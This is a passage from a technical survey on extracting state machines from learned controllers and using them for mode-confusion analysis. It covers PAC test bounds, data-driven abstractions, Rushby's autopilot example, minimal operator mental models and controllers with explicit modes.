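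### The number of random tests

A learner that can query the system can use random tests in place of equivalence queries. According to *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015), Angluin showed that the resulting machine is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). This means that, with probability at least $1-d$, the machine disagrees with the system on at most a fraction $e$ of random sequences.

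To find the number of tests, suppose the proposed machine is wrong on more than a share $e$ of sequences. The chance that it passes $m$ independent tests is less than

$$(1-e)^m \le \exp(-em)$$

The learner may propose many machines, and each one is another chance to accept a bad one. To keep the total risk below $d$, we can allow a risk of $d/2$ for the first machine, $d/4$ for the second and $d/2^i$ for the $i$-th, since these add up to at most $d$. Setting $\exp(-em) = d/2^i$ and solving for $m$ gives the number of tests for the $i$-th machine:

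$$m_i = \frac{1}{e}\left(\ln\frac{1}{d} + i \ln 2\right)$$

Da Silva and Yovine use this formula in their black-box method. For $e = 0.001$, $d = 0.01$ and $i = 10$, it gives about 11,500 tests, and all ten rounds together need at most about 84,000. A computer can easily run this many tests on a network, and the number of tests doesn't depend on the network's size.

The guarantee holds only for the distribution that the tests came from. Suppose the thermostat's timer allows ten "middle" readings instead of five, and the tests are random words of eleven symbols. The two-state machine and the thermostat disagree at the end of only one of the 177,147 possible words, so 11,500 tests miss it about 94% of the time. The guarantee is still correct, because the machine is wrong on far fewer than one in a thousand of these words, but the machine is wrong every time in a room that stays at 20 degrees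 after the heater comes on.

An error of one in a thousand is also large by aviation standards. Certification authorities expect catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If each test were an hour of flight drawn from real operations, $e = 0.001$ would allow a disagreement every thousand hours, a million times as often. Lowering $e$ to one in a billion would require about 11.5 billion hours of tests for the tenth machine, or 1.3 million years. Most disagreements between a machine and a network wouldn't be catastrophic, so the two rates measure different things, but the bound doesn't separate harmless disagreements from dangerous ones.

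### Guarantees for machines built from runs

Control theorists have developed similar guarantees for continuous systems whose equations are unknown. Devonport, Saoud and Arcak (2021), in *Symbolic Abstractions From Data*, divide the state space into cells. For each cell and input, they run the system for one step from random states in the cell and use the results to estimate which cells it can reach. The method does not assume that the system behaves smoothly, but the system must be deterministic, and the analyst must be able to start it from any state.

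One-step samples can mislead when they are chained together. *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems* (Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo, 2022) gives an example in which every run from one cell enters a small part of a second cell, and every run from that part then becomes unsafe. Most random starts in the second cell fall outside that part and stay safe. If the part is 1% of the cell, one-step samples suggest that runs from the first cell have a 1% chance of becoming unsafe, when in fact they all do. In a later paper, Coppola and colleagues object that Devonport and colleagues chain one-step samples in this way, and that the resulting machine therefore lacks the guarantee claimed for it.

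Their own method records whole runs of a fixed length and cuts each run into overlapping sequences of outputs. Each distinct sequence becomes a state, and one state can follow another if the end of the first sequence matches the start of the second. The method's guarantee comes from the scenario approach, a branch of statistics, and bounds the probability that a new run will contain a sequence missing from the recordings. The bound depends on the smallest number of recorded runs that together contain every sequence found. If a few runs are enough, the rest added no new sequences, and the next run probably won't either.

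The bound applies only to runs as long as the recorded ones. Another of their examples is a number between 0 and 1 that halves at each step until it falls below a small threshold, then jumps back to the upper half of that range. With a threshold of 0.001, every run jumps by its eleventh step, but one-step recordings would make the jump look rare because only one random start in a thousand jumps on the first step.

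An operator's actions weaken the guarantee further. In *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration* (2024), Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo choose both the starting state and the inputs at random. The resulting bound then covers random inputs, but a person chooses inputs for a reason. To cover any choice, they multiply the bound by the number of possible input sequences:

| System | Recorded runs | Input sequences | Bound for random inputs | Bound for any inputs |
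|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, 4 steps | 2 million | 81 | 0.015% | 1.2% |
| Mountain Car, 5 steps | 1 million | 32 | 0.075% | 2.4% |

The bound for any inputs limits the share of starting states from which some input sequence produces unrecorded behavior. With 20 operator actions and five steps there are 3.2 million sequences, so multiplying even a 0.01% bound for random inputs by the number of sequences gives a useless bound. Coppola and colleagues point out that the multiplication is exact if each problematic starting state has only one input sequence that reveals the unrecorded behavior. A mode surprise that depends on one unusual series of button presses is such a case.

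Extending the guarantee to longer runs requires assumptions about the system. The strongest result is for contracting systems, where any two starting states draw closer together under the same inputs. For the linear system, five-step recordings gave a bound of 6.2% for runs of any length. But a system that remembers a mode indefinitely can't be contracting, because contraction would eventually erase the difference between its modes under the same inputs.

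The data requirements also limit where these methods work. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that the scenario approach typically needs a separate, independent run for each sample. The main alternative samples states on a grid and assumes a limit on how fast the system's behaviour changes between grid points. For a deterministic system, it can give a guarantee with no probability of error, but the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They conclude that both approaches mainly suit simulators. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses the system's structure to build a factored model with guarantees from finite data, but still describes high-dimensional state spaces as a challenge.

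### Collecting different data

Adding random actions to rollouts pushes a policy into states it would otherwise avoid. For the Atari policies in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul and colleagues ran the policy normally for a random number of steps, then replaced its choice with a random action 30% of the time. They report that this made the rounding networks more robust but give no measurement of the gain. The random actions didn't prevent the Breakout failure.

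Random actions rarely lead far from the usual path. With four actions to choose from, a particular action that the policy wouldn't take has a 7.5% chance at each step, and a particular sequence of five such actions has a chance of about one in 420,000. In a simulator, starting the run in the unusual state is more efficient, although a recurrent policy then also needs a hidden state that fits the situation.

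The benefit of searching for disagreements between the machine and the network is much better documented. Weiss and colleagues and Muškardin both found errors far faster this way than with random sampling. But the search needs a system the analyst can query, so it can't fill gaps in a fixed log.

A search that finds no errors also gives no error rate. Da Silva and Yovine make this point about their own method, which checks whether a network accepts badly nested sequences. One such accepted sequence proves that the network departs from the grammar. Finding none is weaker evidence that it follows the grammar, because the learner selected which sequences to try. Estimating the error rate requires a separate random sample from a fixed distribution, so it makes sense to search first and then run random tests.

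### Coverage criteria

Testers use a coverage criterion to decide what they still have to try. State coverage is the share of a machine's states that the tests visit, and transition coverage is the share of its transitions that they use. For the two-state thermostat machine, one run of six readings (middle, hot, cold, cold, middle, hot) covers both states and all six transitions. The run doesn't reveal the timer, because coverage counts only the states that the machine has. Requiring longer sequences would eventually reveal it, but the number of tests would grow exponentially, as it does with the W-method.

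For mode-confusion analysis, it is better to measure coverage against a list of mode and action combinations that doesn't come from the extracted machine. Rushby's autopilot has four pitch modes, each with the capture armed or not, and four pilot actions, giving 32 combinations. A team can count how many of these appear in its logs and test the others in a simulator. This finds untried operator actions, but only in modes that somebody has already identified.

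Estimated coverage can also indicate when to stop recording. Imenkamp and colleagues study logs of processes such as hospital treatment, and collect events until estimated coverage levels off. They report that this produces more accurate models than fixed-size recordings do. But coverage may level off simply because the recordings have captured ordinary operation, even if rare behaviour is still missing.

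### An explicit "unknown" state

Some transitions will remain unobserved, and the extracted machine should mark them. Many extraction programs omit these transitions or guess them. A safer method sends every unobserved combination of state and input to an extra state called "unknown", which can produce any output and has no transitions to other states. If a model checker finds that neither a bad state nor "unknown" is reachable, the missing combinations can't have hidden a violation.

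An "unknown" state protects against missing combinations but not against wrongly merged states. Suppose no recording of the original thermostat with a timer contains five "middle" readings in a row. The two-state machine already has an arrow from Heating on "middle", so it never enters "unknown", and the timer stays hidden. If each state instead stands for the last five readings, the state for "cold" followed by four "middle" readings has no recorded "middle" reading after it, so its arrow on "middle" goes to "unknown". Remembering more readings makes such gaps visible, but it also increases the number of combinations missing from the recordings.

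When a recorded sequence has no recorded successor, Coppola and colleagues similarly add every successor that the overlap rule allows, and repeat this until the machine has no dead ends. But they add nothing to a state that has at least one recorded successor, so its other possible successors stay missing. An analyst can account for these by also adding an arrow to "unknown" wherever the recordings are too few to rule out another successor.

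A machine with many arrows to "unknown" produces many warnings, but each one gives the team a test to run. With 50 states and 20 inputs, there are 1,000 combinations. If the logs contain 600, testers who know how to reach each state could try the other 400 once each in a simulator in a little over an hour, at ten seconds a run. After deployment, the team can replay new flights through the machine. A single flight that enters "unknown" may just be rare, but a growing number of them suggests that conditions have changed.

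## Running mode-confusion analysis on an extracted machine

An analyst can treat a machine extracted from a learned controller much as Rushby treated his hand-written autopilot, by running it beside a mental model and looking for disagreements. The extra work comes in preparing the machine and in checking the results:

1. Choose the symbols, with the operator's actions among the inputs and the displays and sounds among the outputs.
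2. Extract the machine, keep conflicting transitions, and send every untested combination of state and input to "unknown".
3. Label each state with the facts the operator cares about, such as whether the aircraft will level off.
4. Write the mental model as a second machine with the same input symbols.
5. Run both machines on every sequence of events, and record each sequence that ends in a disagreement or in "unknown".
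6. Replay these sequences on the network to separate real surprises from false alarms, and correct the machine before the next search.

In the extracted machine, a light that stays on should be an output of a state, and a brief sound should be an output of a transition, because a user who misses the start of the light can still see it later but can't hear the sound again. *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, 2013) gives the example of a countdown timer that rings once. A user who misses the ring can't tell whether the timer has reset yet.

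The mental model can come from the operator's manual. Combéfis compared part of a microwave oven's manual with a model of the oven. The first three comparisons failed because the text left something out, such as the signal at the end of cooking. The fourth revealed a mistake in the text, which requires users to press Start after closing the door even though the oven resumes cooking by itself. Manuals for learned controllers probably need this check even more, because their writers have no design to work from.

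### An altitude capture with four missing transitions

Suppose a trained network serves as an autopilot and behaves exactly as Rushby's original rules describe, although nobody has written those rules down. A team extracts a machine from flight logs that cover everything except pilot actions during the few seconds of ALT CAP, when crews left the controls alone. The machine therefore has no transitions from ALT CAP for selecting IAS, VERT SPD or ALT HLD, or for pressing ALT.

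Starting in VERT SPD with nothing armed, the search reaches seven states:

| Pitch mode | Capture armed | Autopilot set to capture | Pilot believes in a capture | One way to get there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT SPD | no | no | no | initial state |
| IAS | no | no | no | select IAS |
| ALT HLD | no | no | no | select ALT HLD |
| VERT SPD | yes | yes | yes | press ALT |
| IAS | yes | yes | yes | press ALT, select IAS |
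| ALT HLD | yes | yes | yes | press ALT, select ALT HLD |
| ALT CAP | no | yes | yes | press ALT, get near the target |

The only events left in ALT CAP are getting near the target, which changes nothing, and arriving, which leads to ALT HLD with no capture in either the machine or the pilot's mental model. The pilot's belief is correct in every row, so the search reports no error. Murφ would fire 38 rules, six in each of the first six states and two in ALT CAP. Rushby's repaired design also has seven states and takes 41 firings, so a gap in the logs produces almost the same output as a safe design.

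If the four missing transitions lead to "unknown" instead, the search reports four sequences of three events each. The pilot presses ALT, the aircraft gets near the target, and the pilot uses one of the four controls. Replaying them on the network gives these results:

| Pilot action in ALT CAP | What the autopilot does | What the pilot believes | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select VERT SPD | climbs with nothing armed | capture in force | passes the target, as the captain did |
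| Select IAS | climbs with nothing armed | capture in force | passes the target |
| Select ALT HLD | holds the present altitude with nothing armed | capture in force | the next climb has no limit |
| Press ALT | stays in ALT CAP and arms the capture again | capture canceled | levels off anyway |

All four are real surprises. Joshi and colleagues found that a model checker sometimes produces several counterexamples that share one underlying condition, and that identifying it often takes domain knowledge. Here the condition is any pilot action during ALT CAP. The replay must also send each action on time. The captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second after ALT CAP began, so a simulator that sends the action a few seconds late would test ALT HLD instead.

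Pressing ALT leads to an eighth state that never appeared in the logs, with ALT CAP active and a capture armed. Testing all six events from this state completes the table, so ten runs in total take the machine from 38 transitions to 48. One of the new transitions is also surprising, because selecting IAS in the eighth state leaves the capture armed even though the pilot canceled it a moment earlier.

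Some programs fill gaps by assuming that unobserved actions do nothing. Combéfis calls this angelic completion, and he calls using an error state like "unknown" demonic completion. With angelic completion, the search reports only the ALT button, because the pilot thinks the capture is off while the autopilot carries on. It misses all three actions that cancel the capture, including the captain's.

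### Testing for hidden modes

To look for hidden modes, the analyst groups the machine's states by what the operator sees, then checks each group for states that respond differently to the same operator action.

The complete autopilot passes this test. One window shows the pitch mode and another shows whether a capture is armed, so all eight states have different displays. The captain's surprise came from a mental model that didn't use this information, so searching only for hidden modes would have missed the problem.

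Now suppose the cockpit has only the pitch window. The autopilot can be in VERT SPD with or without an armed capture, and the window shows VERT SPD either way. Pressing ALT disarms the capture if it was armed and arms it if it wasn't, but the display doesn't change. The difference appears only when the aircraft gets near the target. The test therefore has to compare everything that can follow an action, not just the next display.

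Minimization helps because any two states left in a minimized machine give different outputs after some sequence of inputs. Joshi and colleagues' definition of a hidden mode includes different responses to sensor inputs, so every pair of remaining states with the same display counts as a hidden mode, which can produce a long list. If the thermostat with the timer has a light for heating, its five Heating states share a display and make ten pairs, but an occupant would see them all as one fact, the time left before the heater turns off.

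The display theorem in the flight guidance study covered only modes that the researchers had already listed. Extraction separates states by behavior, so the same comparison on an extracted machine can also reveal an unlisted mode. It can't do this if extraction has merged that mode with another state, but a merged state often has two transitions for one operator action. An analyst who keeps conflicting transitions can search for these.

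The test also assumes that operators remember very little. Joshi and colleagues assumed that pilots remember only what the display showed a twentieth of a second earlier, but a pilot who remembers pressing ALT two minutes ago can tell an armed capture from an unarmed one without a second window. A different calculation determines what the operator has to remember.

### Computing the smallest adequate mental model

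Instead of postulating a mental model, an analyst can calculate the smallest one that would prevent surprises. Combéfis developed this idea from work by Degani and Heymann on generating user interfaces. He separates commands, which the operator gives, from observations, which the system produces. Let $s$ be the system's state and $q$ the mental model's state after the same sequence of events. The mental model gives the operator "full control" if, after every sequence that both can follow,

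$$A^c(s) = A^c(q), \qquad A^o(s) \subseteq A^o(q)$$

Here $A^c$ is the set of possible commands and $A^o$ the set of possible observations. The operator must know exactly which commands are available, but may be prepared for observations that never occur. Without the equality for commands, the smallest model would be useless, because it would have a single state that allows every observation and no commands.

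The condition concerns only which commands are available, so Combéfis encodes modes by giving each state an extra command named after its mode. States in different modes then have different commands, so no adequate mental model can merge them.

One of Combéfis's algorithms merges the system's states and splits the groups where they conflict. Another is a version of L\*. Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2011), in *Learning system abstractions for human operators*, compared learning with merging and found neither clearly better, though learning can handle more types of system. In the version in Combéfis's thesis, each query about a sequence of events has one of three answers. The mental model must accept a sequence that the system can always follow, must reject one containing a command that the system might refuse, and may do either if the sequence contains an observation that can't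 occur. The system is already a finite model, so a model checker can test each mental model that the learner proposes.

Machines with thousands of states are manageable. Combéfis reduced a model of a video recorder from 3,352 states to 2 and a model of an air conditioner from 194,400 to 1,080. The merging algorithm took 49 seconds on the air conditioner, while the other two algorithms he tried didn't finish within 15 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory.

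For the complete autopilot, with states labeled by whether a capture is in force, the smallest adequate mental model has four states:

| State | Select IAS, VERT SPD or ALT HLD | Press ALT | Get near the target | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capture | No capture | Armed | No capture | No capture |
| Armed | Armed | No capture | Capturing | No capture |
| Capturing | No capture | Capturing and armed | Capturing | No capture |
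| Capturing and armed | Armed | Capturing | Capturing | No capture |

The pilot's mental model in Rushby's example had only two states, which is why the surprise was possible. Rushby suggests measuring how hard a system is to operate by the size of the simplest adequate model. By that measure, his repair makes the autopilot a little easier to operate, because the repaired version needs a three-state model.

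The four-state model works only if the pilot notices the change to ALT CAP. If the pilot misses it, the same sequence of events (press ALT, select IAS) sometimes leaves a capture in force and sometimes doesn't, so no mental model of any size is adequate. The algorithms report such cases with an example. Combéfis found two in a model of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients lethal doses in the 1980s. After the operator selects X-rays, confirms and fires, the machine resets itself without any sign, so the operator doesn't know whether the beam is still set to X-rays. When the reset was made visible, a 12-state mental model was adequate for the 68-state system. The calculation failed again when Combéfis treated an eight-second changeover between beam types as invisible, because an operator who corrected the beam type twice could end up with either beam. Combéfis connects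 this confusion with the real accidents.

The displays also determine how much the operator has to remember. For the microwave oven, the smallest model has eight states if nothing is visible, four if the operator can see whether the door is open, and two if the oven also shows what it is doing.

These calculations are dangerous when the machine is incomplete. If the analyst treats the autopilot's four missing transitions as free choices, ALT CAP can merge with the three armed states. The result is the two-state model that Rushby's pilot had, and pilots trained on it would learn the captain's mistake. If the analyst instead treats the missing actions as unavailable, the model has three states and wrongly implies that the controls don't work during ALT CAP.

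Even a correct model describes an ideal operator. It doesn't explain how people become that competent, as Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis (2017) point out in *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control*.

### Naming states

Unlike Rushby's model, an extracted machine has only numbered states, so the analyst has to find out by experiment whether a capture is in force in each one. Leaving the controls alone to see whether the aircraft levels off at the target misses a capture armed in ALT HLD, because the aircraft stays at its present altitude and never gets near the target. Selecting VERT SPD first makes that capture detectable, but gives the wrong answer in ALT CAP, where the selection itself cancels the capture.

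Rushby's label is "yes" exactly when at least one of these tests succeeds. An analyst who ran both tests in every state would have found the captain's surprise while naming the states, before any search. Naming states from a few recorded moments is much less informative, because the names will have the same gaps as the recordings.

The modes that designers name may be too coarse for operators. Combéfis describes a vehicle transmission with eight states, which its designers divided into low, medium and high. The smallest adequate mental model has five states, because a driver needs to distinguish three versions of "low". He suggests defining modes as the states of this smaller model, since an operator never needs to tell apart the original states merged into each one.

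This definition doesn't always determine the modes uniquely. A state may be compatible with two others that aren't compatible with each other, so it can be grouped with either one but not both. The analyst then has to choose the boundary between the two modes, even though the machine is finite and exact.

The boundaries between a network's learned modes can also be blurred. If an analyst defines a car's "hard braking" mode as starting at 3 m/s², a command that drifts between 2.9 and 3.1 switches the mode repeatedly, and the search reports each switch as one the driver didn't ask for. Using two thresholds, such as 3.5 to start the mode and 2.5 to end it, avoids this. But the label for a command of 3 then depends on whether the car was already in the mode, so one extracted state may have to be split in two.

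Combéfis gives each state exactly one mode, which he regards as a limitation. If a state could have several modes, or a mode that doesn't matter, the silent reset of the Therac-25 might not have counted as confusion. With several permitted modes per state, the search needs a rule for when a belief counts as confusion. An analyst looking for clear surprises can report only beliefs that contradict every permitted mode, but ruling surprises out requires reporting any belief that contradicts even one.

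### Learning a model of the driver

Automata learning can also produce a model of the human. Hajnorouzi and colleagues applied L\* to a simulated driver built with ACT-R, a psychological theory implemented as a program. The driver follows another car and chooses its acceleration based on the time gap between them. The input symbols were four levels of this gap. Each output combined the acceleration with the mental steps that led to it, such as "attend", "read" and "encode". Random tests replaced equivalence queries, and the resulting Mealy machine had 13 states and 52 transitions.

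Hajnorouzi and colleagues combined their learned state machine of the driver with models of the two cars, errors in the perceived gap, and an assistance system that can do nothing, warn the driver or brake. A program then calculated when the system should step in so that the car never overtakes the one ahead before its destination. The guarantee depends on the learned driver behaving like the simulated one. They planned to correct the learned machine whenever a full simulation broke a requirement, but hadn't yet done so, and left tests with real drivers to future work.

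Their machine predicts what a driver does, not what the driver believes about the car, so it can't replace a mental model. It could replace the assumption that an operator may do anything at any time, which would reduce false alarms. This would be a mistake for the autopilot, because a model learned from pilots who leave the controls alone during ALT CAP would omit the same four transitions that are missing from the logs.

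### Finding surprises and ruling them out

None of the extraction studies described so far compared its machine with an operator's mental model, so they don't show how well the whole procedure works on a trained network. The closest work is Marquand's master's thesis, *Automated Modeling of Human-In-The-loop Systems*, which started from records of people using a system. Marquand built state machines for a simple menu-based device by working out which inputs were available at each point. For a flight simulator, machine learning could divide the recordings into normal and abnormal states, but it was difficult to connect the pilot's inputs to the changes between them. Mode-confusion analysis needs those connections, and someone who can query the controller is more likely to find them than someone who has only recordings.

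The procedure is most convincing as a way to find surprises. Rushby calls his method refutation rather than verification because he uses it to look for problems, not to prove there are none. He adds that, in hardware and protocol design, fully exploring a simplified model usually reveals more problems than partially exploring the real system. As the platoon study showed, an extracted machine can be quite inaccurate and still be useful in this way, because a false alarm takes only one replay to rule out. A successful replay confirms what the network does, but showing that real operators would expect something else takes a study with people.

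Searching for surprises also makes sense after retraining. Rushby proposes checking the mental model for one aircraft, such as an Airbus A320, against another aircraft, such as an A340, to decide what pilots need to learn when they switch. Similarly, a team could use the machine extracted from the old version of a network as the mental model for the new version. The search would then list changes that experienced operators might not expect, even if the new version scores better.

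Ruling out surprises is much harder, because the machine has to include everything the network can do. The ten extra runs on the autopilot fill every gap in the table, but each run tests only one of the hidden vectors in an extracted state. A verifier would still have to prove each of the 48 transitions for all the vectors in its starting state, or add any transitions it can't rule out. Even then, the result would apply only to the mental model the analyst chose.

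A narrower claim, such as "no pilot action during ALT CAP cancels the capture", may be feasible to verify. It concerns one extracted state and four actions, so a verifier has far less to check, and an analyst can state it without a complete mental model. The claim is false for Rushby's original autopilot, and three of the four replays are enough to show this.

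## Building learned controllers with explicit modes

Most of this work goes into recovering states that nobody declared before training. A designer can instead give the controller a mode variable from the start. At each step, the controller computes a command $u_t$ from the observation $o_t$, using the law for its current mode $m_t$, and then updates the mode:

$$u_t = \pi_{m_t}(o_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = \delta(m_t, o_t)$$

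Because $m_t$ takes only a few values, it can be displayed or passed to a model checker directly. The switching rule $\delta$ is the hard part to train, because choosing a mode blocks the gradient, as rounding does in the networks of Koul and colleagues.

### A cruise controller learned from human drivers

Lin, Verwer and Dolan (2019), in *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data*, studied a controller that follows the car ahead. It is a hybrid automaton, like Henzinger's model of the thermostat and its room. To learn it from recordings of highway driving, k-means first reduces the relative speed, the gap and the car's own speed to ten symbols. A learning algorithm builds a timed automaton from the symbols and the times between them, and clustering then groups the automaton's states into a few modes. Finally, an optimizer fits the constants of a linear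 car-following law for each mode:

$$\dot v = C_1\,\Delta v + C_2\,(\Delta x - \alpha - \beta v)$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $\Delta v$ is the speed of the car ahead minus $v$, and $\Delta x$ is the gap.

The recordings didn't cover every symbol in every state, so Lin and colleagues added the missing transitions and sent them all to the initial state. This is a design decision because the machine is the controller, whereas it would be a guess in a machine meant to describe a network. A driver may still be surprised when the controller changes state without the driver requesting it and loses its record of what came before.

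Lin and colleagues then used SpaceEx, a model checker for hybrid systems, to over-approximate everything the two cars could do. The car ahead could do anything within set limits on speed and braking. SpaceEx could not rule out a collision, and they concluded that a controller learned purely from the recordings is unsafe. The recordings contained no near-collisions, so the controller never learned to brake hard. For a single-mode version, they calculated a maximum braking of 1.68 m/s² (the constants they print give about 1.5), although the car can brake at 4 m/s². Stopping from 33 m/s takes about 136 meters at 4 m/s² and 324 meters at 1.68 m/s².

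Their solution was a safety state that brakes whenever the gap is shorter than the distance the car covers in a set time, such as two seconds. With this state added, they used SpaceEx to prove that the controller never collides in the highway and urban scenarios they tested. The next table shows how the safety state affected how closely the controller resembles human drivers. The error measures how much whole simulated trajectories differ from those of human drivers, and jerk measures how abruptly the acceleration changes.

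| Controller | Error without safety state | Error with it | Jerk without | Jerk with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton, several modes | 0.108 | 0.104 | 0.004 | 0.037 |
| Automaton, one mode | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.003 | 0.032 |
| Conventional controller | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.044 | 0.038 |
| Feedforward network | 0.345 | 0.241 | 0.005 | 0.036 |

The safety state made the learned automaton about ten times jerkier, though still less jerky than human drivers (0.057). Using several modes instead of one made little difference overall, and none to the one-step prediction error.

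The learned modes weren't needed for the safety proof either. SpaceEx also proved that a "random follower", which may choose any acceleration within the car's limits, is safe with the same braking rule, so a neural network with that rule would have been just as safe. In the highway scenario, the car ahead never drives slower than 22 m/s and the follower never faster than 33 m/s, so braking has to remove at most 11 m/s. This shortens the gap by about 15 meters, and a two-second gap at 33 m/s is 66 meters. The proof doesn't cover stationary traffic, where a car at 33 m/s would need about twice the two-second gap to stop.

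### State machines with learned switching conditions

In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020) trained policies that are small state machines. One of them gets a car out of a tight parking space. The first mode drives the car forward and to the left until the gap in front shrinks to 0.31, and the second backs it up to the right until the gap behind shrinks to 0.33. The policy alternates between these modes until the car is far enough out, then a third mode straightens it. Each mode has a constant command, and each switching condition compares one measurement with a threshold. Inala and colleagues could therefore edit the policy by hand, for example by lowering both gap thresholds to 0.1.

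Optimizing such a machine directly worked poorly even on the training problems. The method instead alternates between a "teacher" and a "student". For each starting position, the teacher uses a model of the car to find a fixed sequence of commands, each with a duration. The student sorts the pieces of these sequences into modes and searches for conditions that would end each piece at the right time. The teacher then looks for new sequences that succeed and are close to what the student can already do.

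None of their six tasks needed more than four modes, and they warn that the number of possible transition structures grows exponentially with the number of modes. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) also notes that the complexity of such machines can grow quadratically. Going from four modes to twenty raises the number of possible switches between them from 12 to 380. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) makes each mode more capable by using a readable program instead of a simple command.

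Inala and colleagues trained each method five times and reported the run that did best in training. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, repeated the parking task with 30 state machines and 15 neural networks, and tested them in tighter spaces than those used in training:

| Policy | Average success in training | Average success in test | Share solving all 100 test starts |
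|---|---|---|---|
| State machine | 26% | 16% | 2 of 30 |
| Neural network | 86% | 18% | 0 of 15 |

A good state machine is better than any of these networks, but most attempts to train one fail. This failure rate matters less if a team can make many attempts, because it needs only one good state machine to deploy.

### Gates that choose among sub-policies

A gate is a component that scores several sub-policies at every step and picks one. In *SMoSE* (2024), Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues trained a linear gate together with eight linear sub-policies for simulated robots. They penalized unequal use of the sub-policies because otherwise the gate tends to learn to pick the same few nearly every time. The penalties help training, but they may also spread a task with two natural modes across all eight sub-policies.

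Vincze and colleagues' controller is piecewise linear with at most eight regions, far fewer than a typical ReLU network has. Its command can jump at a region boundary, which a ReLU network's command cannot do. On a walking task the controller scored 4,224, compared with 1,090 for the best earlier interpretable method in their comparison, but on a swimming task it scored 45 against 280. They also trained decision trees to explain the gate's choices, but the trees only approximate the gate, so a display should show the gate's actual choice.

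Hard switching can hurt performance even when the gate is always right. In *SAC-MoE*, D'Souza, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025) trained a separate driving policy for each of two kinds of vehicle dynamics, then tested them where the dynamics changed with location. A switching controller that always knew which dynamics applied scored lower than one of the two policies used alone. In the worst case, the car got stuck at a boundary while the policies took turns undoing each other's maneuvers. D'Souza and colleagues also report that earlier methods for learning sub-policies often degenerate, with one sub-policy running the whole episode or each one handing over immediately.

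A state machine can reduce this chattering by using different conditions to enter and leave a mode, as the parking policy does, but a gate without memory can't.

D'Souza and colleagues avoid hard switching by blending the outputs of several sub-policies, and report up to six times the performance of their baselines in unfamiliar environments. *CMoE* (2026) also uses a weighted sum of sub-policies to control a humanoid robot. *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues for blending when one wrong choice can cause irreversible failure.

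Blending sub-policies makes control smoother, but the controller no longer has a distinct mode. Suppose one sub-policy brakes at 1 m/s² and another at 3 m/s². The car brakes at 1.98 m/s² if their weights are 51% and 49%, and at 2.02 m/s² if the weights are reversed. A display showing the sub-policy with the larger weight would change between these two cases, although the driver would feel no difference. The display would then stay the same as the second sub-policy's weight increased further and braking rose from 2.02 to nearly 3 m/s².

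### A robot that displays its mode

Liu, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning*, trained a four-legged robot to ride a skateboard. A selector reads recent observations and actions and picks one of up to three modes. Each mode has its own network that predicts what the robot will sense next, and the selector learns, without mode labels, to pick the mode whose network predicts best. In tests on the real robot, colored lights showed the current mode. Red meant gliding, blue meant pushing with the feet on the ground, and green meant moving between the two.

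The researchers chose three modes because prediction error fell sharply from one mode to two and hardly improved beyond three. The modes therefore describe how the robot's body moves. The skateboarding reward doesn't train the selector, and a single controller network produces the commands in all three modes. A separate timing signal cues the controller to push or glide.

The lights are useful to an onlooker, but they show the robot's current phase, not what it is about to do. In one sequence, the light turned green as the right front foot lifted, when the change of movement had already begun. It would be better to display the timing signal to warn somebody before the robot pushes off.

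### Deploying the extracted machine

Another way to get explicit modes is to train an ordinary network, extract a machine from it, and let the machine control the vehicle. A mismatch between the machine and the network then doesn't invalidate a safety proof, because the network isn't in use. Only the machine has to perform well and be verified. A missing transition is an unfinished part of the design, which the team can fill in and check.

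Lexpop works this way, and the fair comparison is with other controllers that a program can verify. Hudák and colleagues compared its controllers with those of SAYNT, a planning program that works directly from the model of the environment. On the large drone problem, the extracted controllers scored 0.58 and SAYNT's scored 0.40. On a smaller problem, rocks-16, SAYNT's controller was better, at −36.9 against −48.7. Larger machines also take longer to verify. Verification took up to six times as long for the machines that Alergia produced as for the smaller ones from the discrete memory layer.

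Fidelity still matters for performance. If the rounded Breakout policy replaced the original, the deployed controller would fail to press the fire button. Test results for the network don't carry over to the machine, so the team has to repeat the tests on the machine. If the inputs are images, something has to turn each image into a symbol. Koul and colleagues' machines use a neural network for this, so replacing the policy's memory with a table still leaves an unverified network processing the inputs.

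### Starting a network from an automaton

A designer can also start from a machine and train a network from there. Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026), in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, use state-space models, which are recurrent networks with a linear update. They prove that such a model can reproduce any Moore machine exactly. Each state becomes a vector with a single 1, and each combination of state and input has a column that is added to the current vector. For the two-mode thermostat, Heating is $(1, 0)$, Idle is $(0, 1)$, and the column for a "hot" reading in Heating is $(-1, 1)$:

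$$(1, 0) + (-1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

They tested this on arbiters, programs that decide which of several competing requests to grant. The new task added a fairness rule that depends on the whole history of grants, which no finite machine can track exactly. Networks that started from the original arbiter reached 90% accuracy 243 training rounds earlier, on average, than networks with random weights. The vectors need an entry for every combination of state and input, and some of the larger problems exceeded the available graphics memory.

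Networks trained from random weights did not develop clear states. One learned to imitate a finite machine perfectly, but clusters of its hidden vectors matched the machine's states only partly, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A network initialized from an automaton starts with clear states, but training can change every weight, so an analyst can't assume that the states remain afterward.

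### Handing control to a verified backup

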